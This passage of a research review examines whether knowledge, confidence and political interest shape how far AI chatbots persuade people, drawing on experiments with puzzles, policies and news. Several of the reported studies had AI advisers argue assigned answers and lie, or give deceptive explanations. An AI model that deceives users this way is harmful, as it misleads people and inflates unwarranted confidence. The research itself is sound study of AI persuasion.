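The AIs instructed to argue for a side changed opinions by 10.6 percentage points more than the AIs that talked naturally, which had no detectable effect. The researchers preregistered six possible moderators, five of which concerned how receptive people might be: trust in LLMs, familiarity with LLMs, whether people saw LLMs as neutral, political interest and breadth of news consumption. None of the five was significant after correction for multiple tests.

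Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the persuasive effects are not confined to the least informed. Their evidence is weaker than that wording suggests, because political interest and wide news reading are not the same as knowledge of a policy. Findings by Barabas and colleagues on media coverage suggest that news habits may be an especially poor substitute for a policy quiz.

The result for political interest is also less clear than "no moderation" implies. When the AIs had instructions to argue, talking to the conservative AI instead of the liberal one multiplied the odds of a conservative answer by about 3.3. The estimate for political interest implies a figure of about 2.5 among people one standard deviation above average in interest and 4.4 among people one standard deviation below. This difference is sizeable and in the direction that Zaller's theory predicts, but its p-value before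 correction was 0.049, so the data are compatible with almost no difference and with a much larger one.

This result is weak evidence. With the AIs that talked naturally, the estimate for political interest was in the opposite direction and had a similar p-value. Taken literally, that estimate would mean that interested people moved towards the AI's side and uninterested people moved away from it, although the AI had no effect overall. Three of the 15 tests on these five moderators had p-values under 0.05, when chance alone would produce about one. Aldahoul and colleagues treat all three as noise, which seems right for now.

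The sixth moderator was whether the AI argued against the participant's own party. People moved 6.1 percentage points less when it did. This was the only result that remained statistically significant after correction, and only in the analysis that combined both kinds of AI, though the estimates pointed the same way for each. It also contradicted the researchers' prediction and their pilot study. If the effect is real, it fits the part of Zaller's theory in which people resist arguments that conflict with their politics. Under the theory, this resistance should also be strongest among politically aware people, but testing that would require examining political awareness and party together, with an even larger sample.

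The four topics are among the most familiar in American politics. Most people probably know which party wants stricter gun laws, so even participants with little interest in politics could tell whether an AI was arguing against their side. Recognizing this might take more knowledge if the policy were obscure, and political interest or awareness could then make more difference.

### Tests that measure something else

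Some researchers have tested how people think rather than what they know. In 2024, Valdemar Danry and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed 1,192 people true and false news headlines, along with an AI's explanation of why each was true or false. Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones. Participants also took a cognitive reflection test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Those with high scores were not reliably less swayed by the deceptive explanations.

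That result counts against the idea that careful thinkers are immune to AI persuasion, but it isn't about policy knowledge, since a person can solve the puzzles and still know nothing about the subject of a headline. Someone like Anna, who knows one policy well, might resist a deceptive explanation of that policy but accept one about vaccines.

The *Science* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also recorded political knowledge, but their results on tailoring can't show whether knowledgeable people were less persuaded. The experiments in the table can't establish whether Anna is harder to persuade than Ben until researchers report persuasive effects separately by quiz score.

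| Study | Knowledge measure | Participants | Finding | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* | Self-rated knowledge of an economic topic | 2,144 Americans who held a misconception | No evidence that it changed the effect of a bias warning | Doesn't test whether it changes persuasion |
| Rahman and colleagues | Self-rated investment expertise | 240 American investors | People with lower ratings moved further towards the AI (1.40 against 0.96) | Exploratory, and not significant after correction |
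| Fisher and colleagues | Self-rated knowledge of an obscure policy | 299 American Democrats and Republicans | Similar effects when the analysis included only people with no prior knowledge | No separate estimate for people with some knowledge |
| Fisher and colleagues | Self-rated AI knowledge | The same 299 people | Related to opinion change in one of four analyses | No interaction, and measured after the conversations |
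| Xi and colleagues | AI knowledge, which could mean a quiz score or a self-rating | 813 people in China | More AI knowledge went with larger shifts among people with negative views of the risks | Everyone talked to the chatbot, and the result comes from a subgroup |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | Political interest and breadth of news consumption | 1,523 Americans | No significant moderation after correction | Neither measure is a test or a self-rating of policy knowledge |

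## How confidence and correctness together affect AI persuasion

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, recorded both whether people were right and how sure they were before an AI argued with them, though for puzzles rather than policies. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with one right and one wrong option, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. One question asks which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward. (It moves forward.)

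Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered them again. In most conversations, the adviser was GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, which argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and was allowed to lie. The four experiments produced 3,563 conversations, about 600 of them with human advisers.

In a trial run of the questions, 90 students got 47 percent right but gave an average confidence rating of 64 out of 100, so they overestimated their knowledge. Jones and colleagues treat 0 as a pure guess and 100 as certainty. On that scale, 64 means an 82 percent chance of being right, so the students overestimated by 35 points. If the ratings were percent chances, the gap would be 17 points, but that reading can't be right. Participants in the first experiment gave an average rating of 21 to the questions they were least sure of, and if they had thought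 they had a 21 percent chance of being right, they would have picked the other option. The researchers deliberately chose questions that people tend to get wrong, and hard questions encourage overestimation.

### Learning that an adviser is unreliable

The experiments were mainly designed to test whether people learn how far to trust an AI. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

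| Experiment and adviser | Fifth question | Feedback after each conversation | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI | One they were unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI | One they were unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI | The right answer they were surest of | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3: AI | The right answer they were surest of | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
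| 4: AI | One they were sure of, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4: Human | One they were sure of, right or wrong | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

People became warier of a bad AI adviser only when the researchers told them the right answers. Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times.

The third experiment is a hard test of whether justified confidence protects people from AI persuasion. Everyone began the fifth conversation with a right answer and an average confidence of 95 percent. Without feedback, the AI still persuaded about 44 percent of them to abandon that answer. Other participants got a one-line message with the adviser's answer instead of a conversation. Across the feedback and no-feedback conditions, 17 percent of them switched, compared with 42 percent of people who had a conversation.

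### The same confidence in right and wrong answers

Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which an AI disagreed with the participant, to compare people who were confident and right with those who were confident and wrong. They used only first and fifth conversations in which the AI's track record did not indicate whether it was right this time. The table shows the predicted share of people who switched to the AI's answer, with the name of the voter each case resembles.

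| Initial confidence | Initially right | Initially wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 82% (Finn) | 83% (Carla) |
| 90 percent | 60% (Anna) | 77% (Ben) |

Higher confidence went with a 22-point drop in persuasion among people who were right and a 6-point drop among people who were wrong. The drop among people who were wrong could be due to chance (p = 0.105), but the difference between the two drops is unlikely to be (p = 0.003). The analysis was exploratory. Most of the confident answers came from first conversations and most of the unsure ones from fifth conversations. Among fifth conversations alone, the pattern was weaker and not significant.

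Taken at face value, this result counts against the idea that overconfidence protects people as well as justified confidence does. It fits the working-knowledge account better than earned dogmatism or the simplest Bayesian model, both of which predict that Ben will resist about as firmly as Anna. The result also doesn't meet Humberg and colleagues' test for an effect of overestimation, because Ben moves by an amount between Anna's and Carla's, and the test requires him to move more than both or less than both.

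Confidence was a poor guide to correctness, since 45 percent of the answers people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. Given that mix of right and wrong answers, researchers who recorded only confidence would see the share who switched fall from about 82 percent among unsure people to about 68 percent among confident ones. They might conclude that feeling informed protects people, although most of that drop came from people who were right.

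The main regression in the model study described earlier would also misrepresent this pattern. It includes separate interactions of the chatbot with tested knowledge and with self-rated knowledge, but no interaction among all three, so both kinds of knowledge would appear to protect people. To detect that confidence protects people mainly when it is justified, researchers would have to add the three-way interaction, and estimating it would take an even larger sample.

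The study also compared individual answers rather than types of people. The same participant could resemble Anna on the balloon question and Ben on the next one, so the result doesn't show how people who generally overestimate themselves respond. And on a two-option question, many people who are right but unsure have just guessed correctly. Finn and Carla may look so alike because neither knows much about the question.

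### Switching without persuasion

The percentages in the table don't measure the effect of persuasion alone, because no control group answered twice without hearing from an adviser, and unsure people may switch answers anyway. Jones and colleagues assume elsewhere in their analysis that someone who is 50 percent confident would switch 25 percent of the time by chance, and someone who is 90 percent confident 5 percent of the time. Subtracting those figures leaves 57 points for Finn, 58 for Carla, 55 for Anna and 72 for Ben. Ben would then be the easiest to persuade, as predicted by the theory that people who overestimate their knowledge are more easily persuaded.

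But this calculation assumes that Ben's answer is as stable as Anna's. Graham's repeated surveys suggest it isn't, since people who were certain of a wrong answer were much less certain of it later. If Ben would often have changed his answer anyway, the AI caused less of the change than the calculation implies.

The one-line messages partly test whether confident wrong answers are simply easier to change than right ones. If they were, people should have given them up more often after these messages too. In the first four rounds of the third experiment, among people who got no feedback, 25 percent switched when the message gave the right answer and 32 percent when it gave the wrong one. In conversations, 81 and 48 percent switched. Something in the conversations seems to have made the difference, but only a control group could show whether Ben moved further than Carla because of the AI.

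### Better arguments or better-informed listeners

With only two options, an AI that disagrees with someone argues for the right answer if that person is wrong and for the wrong answer if that person is right. Ben therefore heard a better case than Anna did. AIs made false statements in 94 percent of conversations when they argued for a wrong answer, compared with 7 percent when they argued for a right one. They also gave up in 8 percent of conversations when they argued for a wrong answer, but in only 1 of 1,467 when they argued for a right one.

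Anna may have resisted because of what she knows or because the argument she heard was weak. The AI's concessions don't explain her resistance, because the pattern became slightly stronger when Jones and colleagues excluded the conversations in which the AI conceded. Weak arguments alone don't seem to explain it either. They should have been less persuasive to unsure people too, but unsure people accepted wrong answers about as readily as right ones.

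A likely explanation is that people with some knowledge behind their own answer notice the flaws in arguments for wrong answers. This fits the elaboration likelihood model, in which people who can judge an argument respond more to its quality. It also affects how to interpret Ben's 77 percent. He was wrong and heard a mostly accurate argument, so changing his mind was an improvement. The experiments don't show whether he would be just as easy to mislead.

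Questions with three options could test that. Suppose a quiz asks whether fuel suppliers, factories or car owners pay the carbon tax to the government. Anna correctly chooses fuel suppliers. Ben and Carla both choose factories, but Ben is much more confident than Carla. If a chatbot then falsely tells all three that car owners pay the tax, any difference in their responses can't come from Ben and Carla hearing the truth.

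### Self-rated expertise

Jones and colleagues also asked participants how much they had studied physics, logic and probability. People who reported more study were slightly more confident and more accurate on those subjects, but they were no harder to persuade, and in probability they were, if anything, easier to persuade.

This result is weak evidence that self-rated expertise makes no difference. Participants answered the question after the conversations, when many had just learned which of their answers were wrong, and this could have changed how they described their background. The question was also about study, which isn't the same as feeling that one understands a subject. Only 3 percent of the ratings were "advanced", so the result provides little evidence about people who consider themselves experts.

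Total quiz scores would not have been a good substitute. In the first experiment, they ranged from 30 to 67 percent, roughly the range expected if 123 people guessed. Questions that mislead most people can be used to identify confident mistakes, but not to separate well-informed people from the rest.

### Opposite results for need for cognition

Need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, predicted resistance better than expertise did. Across the first three experiments, people one standard deviation higher on this trait were 3.9 percentage points less likely to switch to the AI's answer. After correction for the ten traits tested, that result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054), but the matching result for changes in confidence remained significant. Participants filled in this questionnaire after the conversations too.

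Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, found the opposite. 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with an AI about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. People with a higher need for cognition reported larger changes of opinion, as did people who were more agreeable, extraverted or trusting of language models. Trust was the strongest predictor. The "only" in the title is unsupported, because without a control group the study can't establish that other people were not persuaded.

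The two studies measured different outcomes. Jones and colleagues compared answers before and after a conversation, while Carrillo and colleagues asked people afterwards how much the conversation had changed their opinion. Because most participants stayed convinced of their original arguments, Carrillo and colleagues advise reading the replies as how influenced people felt. Someone who enjoys thinking may find a conversation stimulating and report a large influence without changing position much.

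The AIs also had different jobs in the two studies. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), which describes the Italian dataset, reports that the researchers told the models to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments and keep the conversation on topic, without giving them a position to defend. Someone who thinks carefully has good reason to reconsider after fair criticism but to resist an argument for a wrong answer, so the same trait could have opposite effects in the two studies.

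The wording of the questionnaires could also have contributed. Jones and colleagues used three statements, all describing a dislike of thinking, such as "Learning new ways to think doesn't excite me very much". Four of the six statements in the Italian study describe enjoying it. Some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire. If those people are also easier to influence, they would appear to have a low need for cognition in the American study and a high one in the Italian study, even if enjoying thinking had no effect on persuasion. The other two Italian statements describe a dislike of thinking and are scored separately, so comparing the results for the two scores would help test this explanation.

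The American result is the better evidence about resistance to an AI that argues for a fixed position, because it is based on changes in people's answers. However, the association is small, and need for cognition does not measure what people know or think they know.

### Detail and tone in AI answers

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 Americans to rate their belief in 12 factual claims and 12 opinions from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI's response to each. Some responses contained more facts, statistics and sources than others. The responses also varied in how sure the AI sounded, with a tone that was hedged ("might", "possibly"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly").

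Beliefs moved towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points with a hedged tone, 15.6 with a neutral tone and 13.2 with an emphatic one. Extra detail added about 4 points when the tone was hedged. A neutral tone also made people more likely to switch sides than a hedged one, but an emphatic tone had no clear effect on switching.

People whose first rating was within 25 points of the middle of the scale changed their ratings more than people with stronger beliefs. Tone and detail also seemed to affect the first group more, but this pattern comes from comparing charts, because the regressions include no interaction between initial certainty and either feature. It may arise partly because people with strong beliefs have less room to move when a response agrees with them.

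In the factual half of the study, the AI was always right, so everyone who disagreed with it was wrong. This half includes people like Ben and Carla, but no one like Anna heard a false argument. Across facts and opinions combined, people with stronger initial beliefs were less likely to switch sides. This suggests that Ben may be somewhat harder to correct than Carla, consistent with the small difference between them in the puzzle experiments.

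AI advice can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared several rhetorical styles and found that confidence rose with every one, including those that didn't improve accuracy. In a more extreme example, from the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21 to 76 percent while accuracy went from 51 to 47 percent.

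### From puzzles to policies

The puzzle results are most relevant to the factual claims inside a policy argument, such as the chatbot's figure of 900 pounds per household, which Anna can question but Ben can't. A good explanation may change Ben's confident belief that factories pay the tax. But a policy opinion also depends on values, so Ben could accept that fuel suppliers pay the tax and still support it as strongly as before.

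Anna's advantage may be smaller in a policy debate. In the puzzles, an AI arguing for the wrong answer usually had to say something false, which gave her an error to find. A chatbot can make a strong case for or against a carbon tax by selecting true facts, and knowing the policy helps Anna against such a case only if she knows what the chatbot has left out.

Some puzzles also have answers that are obvious once someone explains them. For example, if a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, many people say the jar was half full on day 5, but a single sentence is enough to show that it was day 9. The effect of a tax on jobs in ten years can't be proved this way, so people who are confidently wrong about a policy may be harder to persuade than those who are confidently wrong about a puzzle.

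People also have more reason to defend a political position than an answer about a helium balloon. Wu and colleagues found that beliefs moved towards the AI by 15.4 points on factual claims and 10.9 on opinions. This fits the expectation that opinions are harder to shift, although the AI was always right about the facts, which could also explain the difference. Jones and colleagues say it is unclear how well their results apply to politics.

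Their conditions without feedback are the closest to political conversations, because nobody tells voters after each exchange whether the chatbot was right, and a policy's effects may take years to appear. In those conditions, people who rejected some of the AI's false answers were no more suspicious of it on the next question. Anna may catch a false claim about the carbon tax and still accept the chatbot's next claim on a subject she knows less about.

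## Experiments that raise or lower people's sense of understanding

Most of the studies so far compared people who already differed in how much they thought they knew, so other differences between them, such as how much they care about the issue, could explain the results. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing whose sense of understanding to raise or lower, and then trying to persuade everyone. Random assignment balances out the other differences between the groups.

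Such an experiment needs four groups. In this invented example, half of the participants try to explain the carbon tax, which usually makes people feel less informed, and the other half copy out a text. Half of the explainers and half of the copiers then read an argument for the tax. The table shows average support for the tax afterwards, from 0 to 100.

| Writing task | No argument | Argument | Persuasive effect |
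|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a text | 50 | 59 | 9 |
| Explaining the carbon tax | 52 | 57 | 5 |

The argument moves people by 9 points after copying and by 5 after explaining. Explaining also changes opinions by itself, so without the "no argument" groups, researchers would compare 59 with 57 and see a difference of only 2 points.

Even with four groups, the experiment shows that the task changed persuasion but not why. Feeling less informed could be the reason, but explaining a policy is also tiring and makes people think about what they believe.

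The task also changes self-ratings very little. In the first experiment by Fernbach and colleagues, they fell by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Even if each point of self-rated knowledge changed a persuasive effect by 2 points, which would be a strong influence, the task would change the effect by only about 0.7 points. If opinions have a residual standard deviation of 20, a study would need about 90,000 people to detect that reliably. When an experiment of ordinary size finds that explaining changes persuasion a lot, something besides the fall in self-ratings is probably involved.

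### Trying to explain a policy before hearing an argument

In a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Humiston first confirmed, in a much larger study than earlier ones, that people rate their understanding of a policy lower after trying to explain it. Humiston then combined the explanation task with a persuasive argument, and predicted that the argument would have more impact on people who had just tried to explain the policy. Instead, those people changed their position less than the control group did.

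The thesis abstract gives the direction of this result but not its size, and the thesis doesn't seem to have led to a journal article. Humiston suggests that showing people how little they understand may make them less open to persuasion. People who have just failed at something could become defensive and hold on to their opinion to protect their self-image.

Two other explanations don't involve feeling ignorant. One is the rehearsal mentioned earlier, since Ben has just written down his belief that factories pay the tax. The other is fatigue, since people who are tired of writing may read the argument less carefully. Other writing tasks could help tell the three explanations apart.

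| Task before the argument | Defensiveness | Rehearsal | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the carbon tax | Less persuasion | Less persuasion | Less persuasion |
| Explaining how a helicopter flies | Less persuasion | No change | Less persuasion |
| Copying out a text | No change | No change | Less persuasion, if copying is as tiring |

Meyers and colleagues found that explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand other things. The helicopter task is therefore useful because it would make Ben feel less informed without letting him rehearse his views on the tax.

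Dropout is another possible explanation. People often quit explanation tasks, and those who finish may be more stubborn than those who leave.

### Listening to economists after feeling ignorant

*Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* reports five experiments with more than 2,600 Americans, some of which used these other writing tasks. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with an economic statement, such as that trade with China makes most Americans better off. They then saw how 100 people had supposedly answered and rated the statement again. The researchers attributed the same answers either to economists or to members of the public.

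In the first experiment, people wrote nothing beforehand, and the economists' answers moved them no more than the public's did. In the next three, everyone did a writing task first, and the economists' answers moved people more. This happened whether people had explained the economic issue, a city's waste recycling or helicopter flight, which suggests that a general feeling of ignorance was responsible. But it also happened when people had only given reasons for their opinion. Coders found that people asked for reasons wrote much the same things as people asked for explanations, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of explaining.

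Only the fifth experiment randomly assigned people either to explain the issue or to copy out a text. The table shows how far, on average, people moved towards the answers they saw.

| Writing task | Answers from economists | Answers from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the issue | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Copying a text | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Explaining barely changed how much either source persuaded people. However, the groups may not have been comparable, because the analysis included 403 people who had copied a text and only 246 who had explained. The researchers suspect that more people quit the explanation task.

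Their claim that feeling ignorant makes people more receptive therefore depends on pooling all five experiments. In the pooled data, people moved 0.30 points towards economists if they had written an explanation or reasons, compared with 0.20 if they had not. But they moved less towards the public, by 0.12 points instead of 0.21. Averaged over the two sources, persuasion hardly changed. If the pattern is real, feeling ignorant makes people choosier about whom they listen to, so its effect on how far a chatbot persuades them would depend on whether they regard the chatbot as an expert.

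The pattern may not be real, because pooling the experiments compares people who took part in different ones at different times. When the researchers used only the last two experiments, which covered the same five issues, the difference between the writing and control groups was not significant (p = 0.52). These experiments are therefore weak evidence against Humiston's result. They also tested the influence of other people's opinions, not of arguments, so Ben had no arguments to rebut.

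### A chatbot that asks people about their doubts

A chatbot can also try to make people less sure of themselves without arguing for anything. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) tested one in conversations about conspiracy theories in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*. In street epistemology, one person asks another how they came to believe something and whether their reasons are reliable. The chatbot asked people for their reasons and then for their doubts, and it introduced no facts.

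The survey had 2,036 American participants. Those assigned to discuss conspiracy theories rated seven of them from 0 to 10, and the software picked the one rated closest to 8 among those rated at least 6. Participants then either talked to the chatbot about the theory, wrote down their doubts about it, or wrote down their reasons for believing it. A fourth group wrote down their doubts about an ordinary food claim, such as "spicy food is good for the metabolism." Belief fell significantly in all four groups, and none of the differences between groups was significant.

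The chatbot may have had no effect. Every group did something intended to prompt reflection, so there was no untreated group. The software had also chosen beliefs that people rated highly, and regression to the mean would lower such ratings somewhat even without any intervention.

The fall among people who listed reasons for their belief looks more like drift than the result of reflection, because Fernbach and colleagues found that people's opinions did not soften when they listed reasons for their policy positions.

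Meyer and colleagues also found no significant change among people who said it was extremely important to them that their view was accurate. They suspect that these people meant they were confident of being right. If so, the result fits the idea that confidence makes beliefs harder to change, but it could also just mean that confident people give steadier answers.

The experiment is also only indirect evidence about self-rated knowledge, because people did not rate how well they felt they understood the theory. Repeating it with this rating and an untreated group would show whether the questions lower people's sense of understanding, and whether their beliefs weaken as a result.

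### Feeling informed by the message itself

A persuasive message can also make people feel informed. Tormala and Petty (2007), in *Contextual contrast and perceived knowledge*, changed this feeling without changing the message. In four experiments, 232 students read about Brown's, an invented department store they could not have known about beforehand. They first read a message about something else, which described either one aspect of it in detail or six. The information about Brown's seemed more plentiful after the short message than after the long one.

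The table shows average attitudes towards Brown's, from 1 to 9.

| Experiment | Subject of first message | Tone of first message | Tone of message about Brown's | Attitude after short first message | Attitude after long first message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Another store | Positive | Positive | 6.66 | 5.47 |
| 2 | Another store or a car | Positive | Positive | 6.81 | 6.11 |
| 3 | A person | Positive | Positive | 7.25 | 5.64 |
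| 3 | A person | Negative | Negative | 1.89 | 2.87 |
| 4 | Another store or a person | Negative | Positive | 7.52 | 6.81 |

In every experiment, the message about Brown's was more persuasive after a short first message than after a long one. In the first experiment, students rated their knowledge of Brown's at 5.62 out of 9 after the short message and 4.23 after the long one. The two groups' recall also differed somewhat, but that didn't account for the difference in attitudes. In the second experiment, the two groups recalled about the same amount.

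In the third experiment, feeling better informed by a negative message made students like the store less. This counts against the idea that feeling informed just makes something seem familiar, and that people tend to like familiar things. In the fourth, a long list of another store's faults made Brown's less popular. If students had simply judged Brown's by comparison with the first subject, the list should have made it look better.

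The length of the first message was randomized, but the students' sense of being informed was not, so something else that varied with length could have affected both that feeling and their attitudes. The samples were also small, and the subject was an invented shop, about which nobody has a prior opinion to defend.

The finding still suggests that feeling informed could have opposite effects depending on where the feeling comes from. In the Bayesian model, confidence that Ben brings to a conversation raises the precision of his own belief, so his opinion shifts less. If a chatbot makes him feel well informed by listing 25 facts, he assigns more precision to its message and his opinion shifts more. This may partly explain why conversations from which people report learning a lot also tend to shift opinions more.

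### Chatbots and the illusion of explanatory depth

Getting an explanation from a chatbot may also widen the gap between what people think they can explain and what they actually can. Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, tested this with 102 university students and four general questions, such as how zippers work. One group asked a customised ChatGPT the questions, and it returned explanations the researchers had prepared. A second group read the same explanations on a screen without knowing an AI had written them, and a third got no explanation.

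Students rated how good an explanation they could give on a scale from 1 to 7, wrote the explanation, and then rated it. Ratings generally fell, but they fell 0.54 points more in the chatbot group than among students who had read the same texts, and 0.90 points more than among students who had read nothing. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first difference is about 0.05 to 1.03, so that difference could be very small.

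*Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint on the same experiment, adds that the chatbot group wrote less accurate explanations than the students who had read the same texts. The chatbot may therefore have caused the larger drop in self-ratings by making students feel more capable beforehand, or it could have left them as confident as the readers but less able to explain. For example, if both groups expect to write an explanation worth 5 out of 7, but readers then rate theirs 4.5 and chatbot users rate theirs 4, the chatbot group overestimates more without ever having felt better informed than the readers.

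The texts were the same, so their content can't explain the difference. Students who had asked a chatbot may have read less carefully, perhaps because they expected to be able to ask again. So a low test score after a conversation doesn't show that the chatbot gave poor information.

### Confidence and knowledge in political conversations

Political conversations provide some evidence of a similar split. *Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) analysed 397 conversations that 152 people had with a chatbot about party policies in the United States or India, on subjects including crime, unemployment and air quality. The chatbot acted as a tutor. It was given a set of news articles and instructed to help people think through the issues. Before and after each conversation, participants took a quiz on the issue and rated how confident they were that they understood it.

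Participants' confidence rose more when explanation made up a larger share of what the chatbot wrote, but their quiz scores did not. The association between the share of explanation and gains in quiz scores was slightly negative and not significant (p = 0.10).

Furniturewala and colleagues conclude that explanation improves knowledge by getting people to engage more deeply, but their estimate of this indirect effect was significant and negative. They measured engagement by counting words such as "think" and "because" in participants' messages. Taken literally, the estimate means that more explanation went with smaller knowledge gains through engagement.

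Longer conversations were also associated with larger knowledge gains among people who felt capable of understanding and taking part in politics, but not among people who didn't. Political scientists call this feeling political efficacy, and it is similar to self-rated knowledge of politics in general. People who feel capable may ask better questions, or they may know more to begin with.

These are all associations, because the study didn't randomly vary how much the chatbot explained. People who already felt they were following the conversation may have asked for more explanation. The quiz is also an odd test of policy knowledge. One question asked which topic would supposedly be a significant factor for voters in 2024, and the correct answer was climate change. Answering it required remembering the articles rather than understanding a policy. The study also didn't measure opinion change,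 so it can't show whether the people who gained confidence were the ones who were persuaded.

### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

The largest effects on confidence come from Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also see a language model's answer, which was nearly always wrong because the researchers had chosen questions the model couldn't answer correctly.

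In the first two experiments, people declined to answer 36 and 44 percent of the questions without AI, but only 6 and 3 percent with it. In the other three, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
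| 3 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 4 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 5 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 5 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the third and fourth experiments, people chose whether to see the AI's answer. In the fifth, it appeared automatically, and the results were similar. Payment made people follow the AI less often, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. The percentages in the third experiment work out to an average loss of about 38 cents over six questions with AI, compared with about 8 cents without it.

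When there was no payment, the share of right answers fell from about 28 percent to about 9 percent, so many people must have gone along with the AI when they would otherwise have been right, and not only when they didn't know the answer. That seems less encouraging than the puzzle experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which people who were confident and right were the hardest to persuade. But those participants had already committed to an answer, while here people could see the AI's answer before giving their own.

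Only the third experiment measured confidence. Without payment, average confidence was 30 out of 100 among people without AI and 76 among people with it, although the people with AI got far fewer answers right. In effect, the AI made people less aware that they didn't know the answers.

This confidence may reflect trust in the AI rather than self-rated knowledge in the usual sense. Someone who copies an AI's answer can be sure of it while still believing that they know nothing about the film. Marcoccia and colleagues asked how confident people were in their answer, which doesn't distinguish trust in the AI from self-rated knowledge. Asking people how well they would do on similar questions without help would distinguish them.

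Policy questions may also produce a smaller effect, because Ben already has an opinion about who should pay a carbon tax, whereas people have no stake in the colour of a film costume. The researchers also chose questions that made the AI fail, so the results don't show how often people would pick up false beliefs from ordinary use.

### Self-ratings taken after a conversation

If a chatbot can change people's opinions and their sense of understanding in the same conversation, a self-rating taken afterwards doesn't reliably measure how well they thought they understood the issue beforehand. In the invented example below, each row describes a quarter of the people who talked to a chatbot. Only some of them were impressed by it.

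| Self-rating before | Reaction to the chatbot | Self-rating after | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Not impressed | 3 | 4 points |
| 3 | Impressed | 5 | 14 points |
| 5 | Not impressed | 5 | 4 points |
| 5 | Impressed | 7 | 14 points |

People who rated their knowledge at 3 before talking to the chatbot and people who rated it at 5 both changed their opinions by 9 points on average, so self-rated knowledge was not a moderator. But if researchers group people by their rating after the conversation, the average change rises from 4 points among those at 3 to 9 among those at 5 and 14 among those at 7. The researchers might then conclude that people who feel well informed are the easiest to persuade, when the chatbot had produced both the feeling and the change of opinion.

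The error could also hide a real moderating effect. If Carla's sense of understanding starts at 2 and ends at 6, and her opinion shifts a lot, she will count as someone who feels well informed, and her large shift will be averaged with Ben's. Asking for the rating before the conversation avoids both problems, and a second rating afterwards is still useful for measuring the conversation's effect.

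A rise in self-rated knowledge may also affect how people respond to the next conversation. Suppose Carla asks a chatbot to explain the carbon tax, and her self-rating rises from 2 to 5 while her quiz score barely changes. The next day, another chatbot argues for abolishing the tax. As with Ben's overestimation, her new confidence could make her either harder to persuade or less likely to check what she hears. If the first explanation was slanted and she resists the second chatbot, she would also keep the slanted view she got from the first.

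None of these experiments tested whether an inflated sense of understanding makes the next AI argument more persuasive. Researchers could randomly assign people to get an explanation from a chatbot, read the same text, or do neither. They could then randomly assign half of each group to a persuasive conversation. Between the two stages, participants would need to take a quiz and rate their own understanding, because Aslanov and Felmer's students differed both in how well they could explain things and in how far their ratings fell.

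## Overconfidence in studies of AI advice and false news

AI persuasion experiments seldom compare people's self-ratings with their scores, but studies of AI advice and false news often do. Their results seem to conflict. People who overestimate their performance tend to ignore good advice from an AI, which suggests they are hard to persuade, but they also tend to believe more false headlines, which suggests they are easy to persuade.

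People who trust their own judgement too much could both reject true claims and accept false ones. For example, someone might reject a true claim about who pays the carbon tax because it contradicts their beliefs, and accept a false claim that factories are evading the tax because it fits those beliefs.

### Overestimators who ignored an AI

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people multiple-choice logic problems in sets of six. Participants answered each problem, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was right on four problems in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right. On the first set, 101 people overestimated how many they had got right.

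| First set of problems | Underestimated | Accurate | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Switched when they were wrong and the AI was right | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

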